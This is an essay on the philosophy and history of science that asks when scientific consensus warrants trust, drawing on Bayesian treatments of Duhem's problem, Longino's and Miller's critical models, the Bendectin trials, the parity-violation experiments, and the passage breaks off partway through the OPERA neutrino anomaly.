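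The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. Quine thought that people could keep any belief if they changed enough of their others. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but finds none can give up that belief, decide that this is a different street, or even decide that the whole scene is a hallucination. Philosophers now call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem.

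If the evidence can't determine which belief scientists give up, something else must. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, thought it was only a short step from there to explaining their choices by social factors, and sociologists have suggested career interests and political loyalties. Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable. A person can always dismiss contrary evidence as a hallucination, but nobody has shown that doing so is always as reasonable as the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that our standards of reasonableness are also beliefs we could revise, but adds that a gap between evidence and conclusion doesn't show that social interests fill it.

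Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate the logical problem from the one scientists face in practice. Logic alone can't identify the false assumption, but scientists often have other grounds for suspecting one assumption more than another. In the drug trial, the same calculation that left the consensus with a probability of 66% raises the probability of a mislabelled batch from 2% to about 67%. The obvious next step is to analyse some leftover pills. If they contain the right drug, mislabelling is ruled out, the likelihood ratio returns to 1,000 and the probability of the consensus falls to 9%.

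Popper similarly allowed scientists to save a theory by blaming and replacing an auxiliary assumption, provided that they could test the new assumption and tried hard to do so. For example, the physicists who seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011 checked their equipment and found a loose cable. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper by arguing that scientists can measure how well auxiliary assumptions have stood up to tests, just as they do for theories.

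### Dorling's calculation

The philosopher Jon Dorling thought that when a prediction fails, scientists could reasonably decide which assumption to blame before running further tests. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) returns to a case he first analysed in 1979, the Moon's apparent slight speeding up in its orbit over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, and astronomers took it as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers barely lost confidence in Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that the tides and similar influences have too little effect on the Earth's rotation to matter.

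This looks like a community protecting a favourite theory. To show that it could be reasonable, Dorling supposed that an astronomer began by thinking Newton's theory (T) 90% probable and the assumption about the tides (H) 60% probable, and that T and H were independent. Together they ruled out the observed speeding-up (E). If H was false, E had the same probability, q, whether or not T was true. If H was true and T false, the probability of E was only q/50, because hardly any of Newton's rivals predicted such an effect either. The calculation then goes:

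1. If T is true, the probability of E is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × q = 0.4q.
2. If T is false, it is 0.6 × q/50 + 0.4 × q = 0.412q.
3. The likelihood ratio against T is 0.412/0.4, or 1.03. T falls from 90% to 89.7%.
4. If H is true, the probability of E is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × q/50 = 0.002q. If H is false, it is q.
5. The likelihood ratio against H is 500. H falls from 60% to 0.3%.

H loses far more credibility than T even if the astronomer was surer of H to begin with. If T starts at 60% and H at 90%, T falls only to 56%, while H falls to about 7%. Newton's theory survives because its rivals explained the Moon's motion no better. Dorling contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose instead, which other theories could easily explain, so the failed prediction counted heavily against Marx.

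An astronomer who reasoned about Mercury in the same way would have blamed an unseen planet. Nobody had yet thought of the theory that did explain Mercury's orbit. Dorling meant his figure of one in fifty to allow for unknown theories, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate their share. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo (1996) quotes in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, called the question "utterly intractable" because answering it would require predicting the future of science.

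### Where the starting odds come from

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem in which one looks for numbers that give the answer the astronomers reached. If T (Newton's theory) and H (the assumption about the tides) are swapped throughout, the same calculation counts against Newton's theory instead of the assumption. Sober (2004) similarly objects that if probabilities only describe somebody's beliefs, they give no one else a reason to blame one assumption over another.

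Dorling's second set of figures shows that Mayo's reversal requires more than a change in the starting probabilities. The astronomer must also believe that Newton's rivals would have led us to expect the speeding-up, and astronomers could check that for any rival they knew. Her objection to the result for H is stronger. Dorling's astronomer ends up 99.7% sure that the tides or something like them matter, without having measured any such effect. Mayo would say only that the observation gave no good reason to reject Newton, because nobody had yet tested the assumption about the tides severely enough to rule out an error in it.

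She also denies that scientists' opinions of a theory should affect where they place the blame. Her example is the 1919 solar eclipse, when Arthur Eddington's expedition measured how far the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending as Newton's. One telescope in Brazil gave 0.86 seconds of arc, almost exactly Newton's figure, and Eddington blamed its mirror. According to Mayo, his enthusiasm for Einstein only made opponents more suspicious, and what mattered in the debate was a technical analysis implicating the mirror.

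Strevens, in *The Essential Subjectivity of Science*, reads the episode differently. He says Eddington had no direct evidence that the mirror had distorted in the heat, couldn't go back to check, and followed his instincts. In 1979 astronomers at Greenwich remeasured the Brazilian plates with modern equipment and got about 1.55 seconds of arc, much nearer to Einstein's 1.75 than the original figure was. That supports Eddington's suspicion of the original figure but doesn't show that he had enough evidence for it in 1919.

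If starting probabilities matter, the evidential model needs an account of where they come from. The 99 to 1 odds in the drug example should reflect earlier trials. But few pharmacologists will have read all those trials, and most will have learned from teachers and textbooks that the drug is harmless. The number of experts who hold a view, which the model is meant to exclude, may therefore still have some influence through the starting odds. Kuhn thought that each scientist would have to complete any such calculation with personal judgments. He added that agreement among scientists doesn't show that they no longer rely on those judgments, since social pressures might explain the agreement.

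The usual reply is that enough evidence will lead people to agree wherever they start. Suppose one pharmacologist starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the consensus, and a more stubborn colleague starts at 9,999 to 1. Both then learn of several independent trials, each with a likelihood ratio of 50 against the consensus.

| Contrary trials | Consensus probability, starting at 99 to 1 | Consensus probability, starting at 9,999 to 1 |
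|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 66% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 7% |

The two are furthest apart after the second trial, when one has abandoned the consensus and the other still accepts it, though both have followed the same rule. After the third, both reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a general result of this kind, in which opinion converges on the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. Strevens, in *Baconian Convergence*, thinks this is how physicists came to accept Einstein's theory of gravity. So many later measurements favoured Einstein that the Brazilian plates stopped mattering, and physicists didn't have to settle what was wrong with Eddington's telescope before accepting the theory.

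This reply assumes that the pharmacologists agree on the likelihood ratios and their estimates are right. The 2% risk of mislabelled pills is also a judgment, and a whole field can misjudge it. If the true risk is 20%, each trial's ratio can't exceed 5, and two contrary trials leave the first pharmacologist's confidence in the consensus at 80% instead of 4%.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how such a judgment can depend on a scientist's field. Kelvin calculated from the temperature of the rocks that the Earth had been cooling for only 20 to 40 million years, while Charles Darwin's theory of evolution needed hundreds of millions. As Strevens tells it, the physicists trusted their extrapolation and doubted evolution, and the biologists did the reverse. The Earth is more than 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had assumed that heat reaches the surface only by conduction through solid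 rock, and he couldn't have known at first that radioactive elements warm the crust. The biologist Thomas Huxley, who knew little about the physics of heat, granted that Kelvin's mathematics was impeccable but attacked his assumptions, which most physicists had found natural.

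## Consensus as the result of open criticism

Huxley was able to attack Kelvin's assumptions, perhaps because he had never learned to take them for granted. On the critical model, a community needs people like him, because the value of its agreement depends on how it was reached, and above all on whether people with different assumptions had a real chance to object.

The American philosopher Helen Longino developed the best-known version of this view in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She starts from the gap between evidence and theory that worried Duhem and Quine. Scientists fill this gap with assumptions, and they rarely notice the ones all their colleagues share.

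Boaz Miller's 2024 book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, gives an example from biology. Textbooks used to describe fertilisation as if an active sperm rescued a passive egg, and biologists widely claimed that the sperm forces its way in by beating its tail. The evidence suggests that the tail is too weak for this, and that the egg immobilises the sperm chemically and draws it in. Feminist critics pointed out that biologists had been telling a fairy tale about a prince and a sleeping beauty. Criticism could expose the assumption that the egg is passive, but experiments were needed to find out what the egg does.

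### Longino's four norms

Longino sets out four norms for communities. Rolin (2021) stresses that they apply to the community, not to its individual members, so a biased and stubborn scientist can do little harm if others can answer her.

A community needs public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, so that objections reach the people who could act on them. It also needs uptake of criticism, meaning that members respond to objections and change their views when they have no good answer. Otherwise, a field could publish every objection and ignore them all. Dissenters have the same duty to respond to the replies they get.

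Shared public standards give both sides something to appeal to besides preference. When Karl Strehl complained in 1931 that Einstein's metric was not to his taste, he named no standard that the theory could have met or failed. Such standards also restrain the majority, which can't reject a critic's experiment for a fault it tolerates in its own.

Longino calls her last norm "tempered equality of intellectual authority". A person's rank, sex or race shouldn't decide whether others listen to them. The equality is "tempered" because ability and relevant expertise still count. This norm guards against mistakes that survive because a famous professor made them and junior colleagues are afraid to point them out.

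A community can follow all four norms and still hear no criticism, as Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson objected in 2005. Nobody is known to have stopped Eva Hansen-Melander's group from announcing its count of 46 chromosomes.

### Oreskes on why to trust science

Naomi Oreskes, who counted climate abstracts in 2004, did not always hold the critical model. In 2007 she argued that the consensus on climate change deserved trust because the theory had the marks of a good one, such as successful predictions and agreement between different kinds of evidence. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, points out that on this argument the consensus itself adds no reason to trust the theory, since a theory with those marks would be just as credible if only a minority of scientists accepted it.

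In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), Oreskes draws on Longino and bases trust in science on sustained scrutiny by a diverse community. She suggests asking whether its members differ in their ideas, preferred methods and values, as well as in age, gender, race and country. She also suggests asking whether they have used different methods and kinds of evidence, whether dissenters have had ample opportunity to make their case, and whether the community can criticise itself. She thinks openness matters most early on, when a field can easily close off a line of research too soon.

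British policy at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows what can happen when a consensus isn't openly criticised. In early 2020 the government's scientific advisers agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK. Two House of Commons committees later blamed "a degree of groupthink" and said that ministers should have questioned the advice. Miller admits that the committees had the benefit of hindsight, but other countries were already trying different approaches, so the advisers and ministers could have known at the time that there were alternatives.

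### What best explains an agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller (2013) holds that an outsider may infer that a claim is true from experts' agreement on it if the best explanation of their agreement is that they know it. In the same way, someone who hears squeaks in the kitchen, finds gnawed cheese and sees a hole under the cupboard can reasonably infer that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three.

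Other explanations for a consensus need to be ruled out. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may all be wrong because of misleading evidence or a shared bias. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to truth. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that concealed major disagreements about safe doses. According to the philosopher and historian John Beatty, the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

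Miller proposes three conditions which together make knowledge the best explanation. Each is a matter of degree.

*Social calibration* means that the experts agree on the same thing. At a 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo, delegates reached a consensus on population policy partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings, so it is unclear what they agreed on. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world, but they use the same mathematics and derive the same predictions. Miller thinks this is enough for social calibration, provided we limit the consensus to what they share.

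*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that the consensus rests on several kinds of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion. If a pattern in a sample shows up under different types of microscope, it probably isn't an artefact of any one instrument. The forty studies that found 48 chromosomes would satisfy this condition poorly. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because scientists have several respectable methods for combining evidence that can give different answers. But the community must not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to go against the consensus.

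*Social diversity* means that people with different backgrounds and interests share the consensus. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. Population studies and chemical analyses both support this claim, and nothing looks wrong with their assumptions. But if tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of the research, their money may be the best explanation of the agreement.

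The philosopher Jacob Stegenga doubts that diversity is necessary in itself. He thinks that stricter rules for assessing evidence can give a community the same protection, and that too much diversity can make it harder to agree on the evidence. It also seems right to object that the tobacco studies were never independent, but an outsider who read only the methods sections would not discover who paid for them. Diversity is useful partly because it gives some protection against shared causes of error that nobody has thought to look for.

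Even a diverse group can agree on something false. Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, had argued that knowledge best explains an agreement if the group is large, nobody coerced it, and its members share no bias or interest that could explain the agreement instead. Miller replies that different people can make the same mistake for different reasons. In the case of stomach ulcers, an influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in a one-time cure. Miller therefore considers the evidence as well as the people who agree.

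### The Bendectin trials

Miller applied his conditions to a series of American lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Parents sued the manufacturer, Merrell, claiming that the drug had caused birth defects. Trial courts tended to side with the families in the early 1980s, but from the middle of the decade they mostly sided with Merrell, partly because scientists had come to agree that the drug did not cause birth defects.

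Miller argues in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts* that the judges were not entitled to rely on that agreement. The trials involved four kinds of evidence: the drug's chemical structure, tests on cells and tissues, animal experiments, and studies of people. Most of the human studies between 1981 and 1994 found no effect, and a few were inconclusive. Of nine animal studies between 1981 and 1988, four found harm, three found none, and two were inconclusive. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology*, doubting that anyone had established the drug's safety.

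Nobody did the further animal research that might have settled the matter. Courts increasingly refused to rely on animal studies or even admit them as evidence, so there was little demand for more. The judges were therefore deferring to an agreement they had helped bring about. Miller concludes that this agreement was in practice among epidemiologists, who study disease in human populations, and that it failed the conditions of consilience and diversity.

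The legal scholar Joseph Sanders, whose history of the trials supplies most of these facts, reads the animal results differently. He thinks they fit the human studies, and that Bendectin does either no harm or too little to detect. The way researchers run such experiments gives his reading some support. To save money, they give large doses to a few animals, and almost any substance does harm at very large doses, so a harmless drug might well produce mixed results. Miller answers that the experts were still disputing how much weight animal studies should get, and that a court can't settle such a dispute by citing the consensus of one side.

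Miller claims only that when a consensus fails his conditions, the agreement adds nothing to the evidence. The consensus may still be correct, and the evidence for it may be sufficient. He does not say that Bendectin was dangerous or that the courts ruled wrongly. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a drug with the same two active ingredients for the same use, so the consensus on Bendectin was probably right.

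### Solomon's case against consensus

In *Consensus in Science* (2001), Miriam Solomon argues that scientists have often made progress without consensus, and that consensus is therefore not a special mark of truth, rationality or progress. She doubts that it deserves so much attention and would prefer a theory of dissent that treats consensus as the special case in which dissent approaches zero.

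Her book *Social Empiricism*, from the same year, offers such a theory. Many things draw scientists to a theory, including its successes, their training, their pride and their ideology. She thinks a field is working well when empirical success draws scientists to each rival theory in proportion to how much success it has had. Suppose one theory of a disease has led to a working drug, while another correctly predicts who will fall ill. Both should attract researchers, and a consensus on either would be a mistake. Consensus is justified only when one theory has all the success, which Solomon thinks is rare. She concludes from her historical cases that fields have often agreed because unrelated influences happened to push their members in the same direction. Miller's argument about ulcers draws on this idea.

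She is just as sceptical about organised attempts to reach agreement. A consensus conference like those of the NIH comes too early if the evidence is too weak and is redundant if the evidence is already clear. It can help only in between, and she thinks the NIH usually missed that moment. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such conferences can also answer practical policy questions that researchers don't normally ask.

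Solomon's argument works against anyone who thinks a science must aim at agreement, but it doesn't show that outsiders can never learn anything from agreement. A patient has to choose a treatment even while researchers are right to pursue two theories. If one theory does have all the success, the fact that scientists with different training and politics have all come to accept it is some evidence of that success.

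She also doubts that discussion makes groups more accurate, which threatens the critical model more directly. She and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cite studies in which deliberation made groups more extreme, and they would prefer to collect people's judgements separately and combine them. Habermas cites other studies in which public discussion brought people closer to the truth. The evidence is mixed, and discussion makes people's judgements somewhat less independent. But scientific criticism mostly takes place in print and over years, among people who can go away and run an experiment, so studies of groups deliberating together may have little relevance to it.

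### A minority that stays on the record

Nobody should expect a good consensus to be unanimous. In Miller's example, each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 accept it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that complete agreement can even be suspicious, since somebody may have silenced the dissenters.

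John Beatty and Alfred Moore, in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), propose that scientists aim for a different kind of agreement, in which the minority still rejects the theory but agrees with the majority that the discussion was adequate and that the theory can stand as the group's position. They also think effective discussion needs people who really hold the minority view. *Disagreement and the Ethics of Belief* describes research that supports this, in which groups with genuine disagreement did better than groups whose members only played devil's advocate.

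An outsider could learn a good deal from a minority that says it had a fair hearing. Dissenters who have lost an argument have a motive to complain about how the majority treated them, so they speak against their own interest if they say that the majority understood their objections and answered them seriously. The 1956 report on radiation gave its readers no such testimony, because the geneticists hid that there was any disagreement.

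In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) suggests that scientists who can't reach a consensus should publish a minority report beside the majority's, because a majority report alone can hide evidence that conflicts with it. She considers the objections that minority reports would weaken the group's cohesion, give fringe views a platform or let elites capture the process. The worry about fringe views is serious, because a reader who sees two reports may assume that the case for each is about equally good.

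### Who decides whether a criticism has been answered

In 2002 Alvin Goldman, another critic of Longino, posed a dilemma for her. If her norms are read generously, creationists with their own journals and reviewers satisfy them, but if they are read strictly, evolutionary biologists fail, since most of them don't bother to answer creationists. Longino replies that the norms require criticism from the full variety of perspectives, and that creationism would not survive it. But then somebody must decide when a community has answered a critic well enough to stop listening, and neither the community nor the critic is neutral.

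This is worse for outsiders. Most people decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe, as Elizabeth Anderson observes in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She wants tests that a person with a high-school education and access to the Web could apply. Several of Oreskes and Miller's questions are of this kind. With some effort, an outsider can find out who paid for the studies, whether the researchers come from several countries, and whether anyone published a reply to the critics.

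It is much harder to judge whether a reply to criticism was good than whether there was one. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann point out that dissenters usually have arguments, and that outsiders can't easily tell a new objection from the stubborn repetition of an old one. Companies that want to delay regulation can exploit this by paying people to keep raising objections.

Miller thinks judges and juries can cope because they would be assessing a community, not its science, and courts already make social judgements when they ask whether somebody took "reasonable care". But his own case suggests that they would have to assess the science too. To decide whether the consensus on Bendectin had ignored contrary evidence, a judge had to know whether four positive animal studies out of nine counted as contrary evidence, which is a question for toxicologists. Scientists in neighbouring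 fields may be the best people to ask, since they can follow the argument but have less at stake.

### Evidence of truth, or part of knowledge

The critical model treats surviving criticism as evidence that a claim is true, not as what makes it true, and this evidence can be strong or weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of true claims would survive a certain round of criticism but only 30% of false ones. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the claim's favour. If the critics share the mistaken assumption behind a false claim, it may also have a 90% chance of surviving. The ratio then falls to 1, and survival is no evidence for the claim, however many critics took part.

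Longino's own account goes further and makes criticism part of what knowledge is. By her definition, a community knows a claim only if the claim has survived criticism under the four norms from as many perspectives as the community has available. A lone investigator with a true belief and excellent evidence would not yet have given the community knowledge.

But she does not make truth depend on acceptance. Her definition also requires the claim to "conform" to its object well enough for the community to carry out its projects. She prefers "conform" to "true" because scientific knowledge includes maps, models and diagrams, which can fit their objects more or less closely. On her account, the seven friends who thought the last train left at 11:40 would not have known it, even if they had argued about it thoroughly, because they would have missed the train.

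Miller objects that two communities could follow the same norms and end up knowing incompatible things. Somebody in one community thinks of a better theory and the community adopts it, while nobody in the other does, and the old theory survives all the criticism it gets. If both theories work well enough for their users' purposes, Longino has to call both knowledge. Miller therefore also requires the justification to be good in fact, not only by the community's standards. A community that has answered every objection raised can still fail to meet this requirement because of one that nobody has thought of.

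## When a single result overturns an accepted claim, and when it does not

Until 1956, physicists relied on the basic principle of parity conservation in weak interactions, and hardly any had objected that it was untested there. Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang then raised the objection, and within seven months experimenters had shown that the principle was false for those interactions. In 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, which would have refuted an even better-known principle, and most physicists rightly didn't believe it. Nearly every physicist had accepted both principles, so the level of agreement could not have distinguished the two cases.

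### A principle that nobody had tested

The overturned principle was conservation of parity, the idea that the laws of physics are the same for left and right. Under this principle, if a process can happen, its mirror image can also happen, and does so equally often. In *Parity*, Forman (1982) imagines giving the order "Right face!" to an intelligent being in a distant galaxy who can't see us. The being couldn't know which way to turn unless we could describe an experiment that comes out differently on the left and on the right, and physicists knew of no such experiment.

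Eugene Wigner introduced parity into quantum mechanics in 1927 to explain patterns in the light from atoms. According to Wróblewski's *The Downfall of Parity* (2008), physicists trusted it so much by 1933 that Wolfgang Pauli rejected a theory of Hermann Weyl's for violating it. The trouble began in the early 1950s with two particles, then called tau and theta, that had almost the same mass and lifetime. Theta decayed into two pions and tau into three, and the two sets of pions have opposite parity. If mirror symmetry held in the decays, tau and theta had to be different particles.

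At a conference in Rochester, New York, in April 1956, Richard Feynman asked what would follow if the parity rule were wrong. He asked on behalf of his roommate, the experimenter Martin Block, who thought the experts wouldn't listen to him. The theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang then went through the evidence. In *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions* (1956), they reported that experiments supported mirror symmetry very well for electromagnetism and for the strong interaction, which holds nuclei together. For the weak interaction, which causes radioactive beta decay and the decays of tau and theta, the symmetry was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

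Physicists had done many experiments on beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. But to detect a difference between left and right, one has to measure a quantity that a mirror reverses, such as the direction of the electron relative to the spin of the nucleus. The experiments that Lee and Yang reviewed had not measured such a quantity, so their results would have been the same whether or not mirror symmetry held. Neither the large body of data nor the near-unanimous agreement among physicists therefore supported the false claim that mirror symmetry holds in beta decay.

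Lee and Yang asked for a test of mirror symmetry but didn't reject it, so they were not quite dissenters. Within weeks they submitted another paper proposing a rival solution to the puzzle, in which the symmetry held.

Physicists had also missed some evidence. In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues bounced electrons from radium off two gold targets in succession and detected different numbers of electrons depending on whether the path was left-handed or right-handed. Their Geiger counters were unreliable, and some runs showed no difference. Cox's student Carl Chase later replaced the counters with a better detector and saw the effect in nearly every reading. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, explains that physicists knew of these odd results but that nobody, including the experimenters, connected them with parity. One of Cox's colleagues later said that their understanding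 of parity had been "nearly nil".

### Cobalt near absolute zero

Lee had consulted Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on beta decay at Columbia University, and she cancelled a trip to China to try one of the tests he and Yang had in mind. She needed colleagues who could line up atomic nuclei at very low temperatures. On 4 June 1956, before Lee and Yang had submitted their paper, she telephoned Ernest Ambler at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in Washington. The result often goes by Wu's name alone, but NIST describes a collaboration of about six months between her and four of its researchers: Ambler, Raymond Hayward, Dale Hoppes and Ralph Hudson.

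The experiment used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal whose nuclei spin. Suppose a nucleus spins anticlockwise, seen from above, and tends to emit its electrons downwards. In a mirror standing next to it, the electrons still go down but the nucleus spins clockwise. If that mirror image is turned upside down, the nucleus spins anticlockwise again while the electrons go up. If both versions are equally common in nature, as mirror symmetry requires, a collection of nuclei that all spin the same way must emit as many electrons upwards as downwards.

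The team put the cobalt in a thin layer on a crystal and cooled it to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero so that thermal motion would not disrupt the alignment of the nuclei. They then aligned the nuclei with a magnetic field, counted electrons with a detector two centimetres above the cobalt, reversed the field and counted again.

The electrons favoured the direction opposite to the spin. Lee and Yang had worked out that the intensity at an angle θ to the spin should be proportional to 1 + a cos θ, where a is zero if mirror symmetry holds. In *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) made a rough estimate that a was negative and at least about 0.4 in size. If a is −0.4, the relative intensity is 1.4 directly against the spin and 0.6 along it, and about 60% of the electrons leave in the half of space opposite to the spin.

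A fault in the apparatus might also have produced a difference, so the team looked for ways to make the difference disappear. As the crystal warmed over about six minutes, the nuclei lost their alignment, which the team tracked through the nuclei's gamma rays. The imbalance in the electrons vanished at the same time. To check whether magnetic fields were bending the electrons' paths, the team mounted some cobalt in the same fields but where it would stay too warm to align. This cobalt showed no large imbalance.

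The team got its first good readings on 27 December 1956. Hudson later wrote "PARITY NOT CONSERVED!" at the top of that page of Ambler's notebook, as NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics* shows. But the team couldn't reproduce the effect consistently over the next few days, and they kept checking until about two in the morning on 9 January, when they celebrated with a bottle of wine.

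### "Parity is dead"

By then another team had seen the symmetry fail in a different process. Leon Lederman, a colleague of Wu's at Columbia, heard about her preliminary results on Friday 4 January. With Richard Garwin and a graduate student, Marcel Weinrich, he set up a test in little more than 48 hours, using muons from the university's cyclotron.

A pion decays into a muon and a neutrino, and the muon then decays into an electron and two more neutrinos. If the first decay violates mirror symmetry, the muons' spins line up with their direction of travel. If the second does too, more electrons come out at some angles to that direction than at others. Garwin saw that he and his colleagues could measure this by turning the muons' spins with a magnet instead of moving their heavy counters around the target. As they changed the current in the magnet, the electron count rose and fell, and they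 put the magnitude of the asymmetry coefficient a at about one third. They also tried muons from pions that had come to rest. These muons fly off in all directions, so their spins have no common alignment, and changing the current made no difference to the count.

At about six in the morning on 8 January, Lederman telephoned Lee to say, "Parity is dead." Both Columbia papers reached the *Physical Review* on 15 January. Two days later, Jerome Friedman and Valentine Telegdi in Chicago submitted a third paper, based on the tracks that muons and their decay products leave in photographic emulsion. They had started without knowing of Wu's experiment, and measured the size of *a* as 0.174 ± 0.038 from 2,000 decays.

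A group in Rome had tried this method even earlier, in the summer of 1956, but hardly anyone noticed their result. With only 410 decays, they got 0.13 ± 0.10. This was in the right direction but little more than one standard deviation from zero, so chance could easily have produced it.

### Why physicists changed their minds within days

Few leading physicists had expected this. Lev Landau called the idea nonsense in October 1956, and Feynman bet a colleague $50 to $1 that the symmetry would hold. On 17 January 1957 Pauli, who hadn't yet heard the news, wrote, "I do not believe that the Lord is a weak left-hander." Two days later, according to APS's *October 1956* (2022), he sent a second note asking how certain the news was. The three papers reached him on the 21st and convinced him. Franklin thinks that any physicist who saw these results believed them, and calls the episode perhaps the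 clearest crucial experiment in the history of physics. Lee and Yang received the Nobel Prize that year, but Wu and the bureau's researchers did not share it.

The old claim was easy to give up because nobody had evidence for it in the weak interaction. Physicists could keep everything they had learned about mirror symmetry in electromagnetism and the strong interaction, where the tests were good. Giving up the claim also meant that tau and theta could be one particle that decays in two ways. Pauli soon began asking why the *strong* interaction was symmetric.

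The results were also hard to explain as errors. A miscalibrated counter would have miscounted warm cobalt as well as cold. The cryostat in Washington, the cyclotron in New York and the emulsion in Chicago were separate, so a fault in one couldn't have affected the others. The Columbia experiments were not fully independent, because Garwin, Lederman and Weinrich knew what Wu's team had found before they began. That might have mattered if they had been judging faint images by eye, as the chromosome counters did, but they had electronic counts that varied with the current. The Chicago pair had begun without knowing Wu's results.

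Every theory with mirror symmetry predicts that *a* is exactly zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Discovery of Parity Nonconservation* points out that the experiments therefore decided between two classes of theory, so nobody could rescue the symmetry by adjusting the details of one theory of beta decay.

### Sixty nanoseconds too early

On 23 September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a neutrino detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through rock almost unaffected, and these had come about 730 km from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

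Light would take about 2.4 thousandths of a second to cover the distance. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would put them about 18 metres ahead of a light beam at the finish. The team gave a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds for possible errors in the equipment. The combined uncertainty is √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds, and the early arrival was six times that. If the uncertainties were right and only chance was at work, a result this far out would occur about once in 500 million tries.

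This was careful work by a large collaboration from more than thirty institutions. They measured the distance to within 20 cm. They also monitored the laboratory's position continuously by GPS and found that an earthquake in 2009 had shifted it by about 7 cm, too little to matter for the result. They synchronised the clocks at the two ends using GPS satellites and had the Swiss and German national measurement institutes check the link. They recorded about 16,000 neutrinos over three years.

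But six standard deviations covers only chance and the errors the team had thought of. An unknown delay in the timing equipment would have the same effect on all 16,000 neutrinos, and recording more of them wouldn't reveal it. Light travels through about 12 metres of optical fibre in 60 nanoseconds, and the timing signal at Gran Sasso travelled through more than eight kilometres of it. Wu's team could make their effect disappear by letting the cobalt warm up, but the OPERA physicists had no comparable way to switch theirs off, because the distance was fixed and their result was a constant offset.

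There was also strong evidence against the OPERA result. Physicists had looked many times for violations of Einstein's theory and found none. In 1987, detectors picked up neutrinos from an exploding star, and their arrival time showed that they travelled at the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed it by 25 parts in a million. If the star's neutrinos had been that much faster than light, they would have arrived about four years before the star's light.

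A defender of the result could reply that the neutrinos from the star had less than a thousandth of the energy of those from CERN, and that perhaps only energetic neutrinos outrun light. This would be a little like the parity case, where a principle failed outside the domain in which people had tested it. The OPERA team saw no sign that more energetic neutrinos were faster, but their measurements were too imprecise to rule it out. The suggestion wasn't absurd, but it required neutrino speed to rise with energy in just the right way to escape the earlier tests, whereas a timing fault required only one mistake.

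The physicists involved said much the same at the time. In the CERN announcement, OPERA's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, called the result a complete surprise and said months of cross-checks had found no fault in the instruments. CERN's research director, Sergio Bertolucci, said they needed independent measurements to rule out a more mundane explanation. The OPERA paper deliberately offered no theory of what the result might mean, so even the people who had made the measurement weren't asking anyone to give up relativity.

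### The connector and the clock

Some critics doubted the way the team had timed the neutrinos' departure. CERN sent protons in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, about 170 times as long as the supposed head start. Nobody could tell which proton had produced which neutrino, so the team had to compare the shape of the bursts with the pattern of arrivals. In October and November 2011, CERN therefore sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, spaced widely enough that the team could match every neutrino with its pulse. The team kept 20 neutrinos from this run, and they were early too.

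That test ruled out one explanation, but it used the same detector and clock, so it could not have revealed a fault in the clock.

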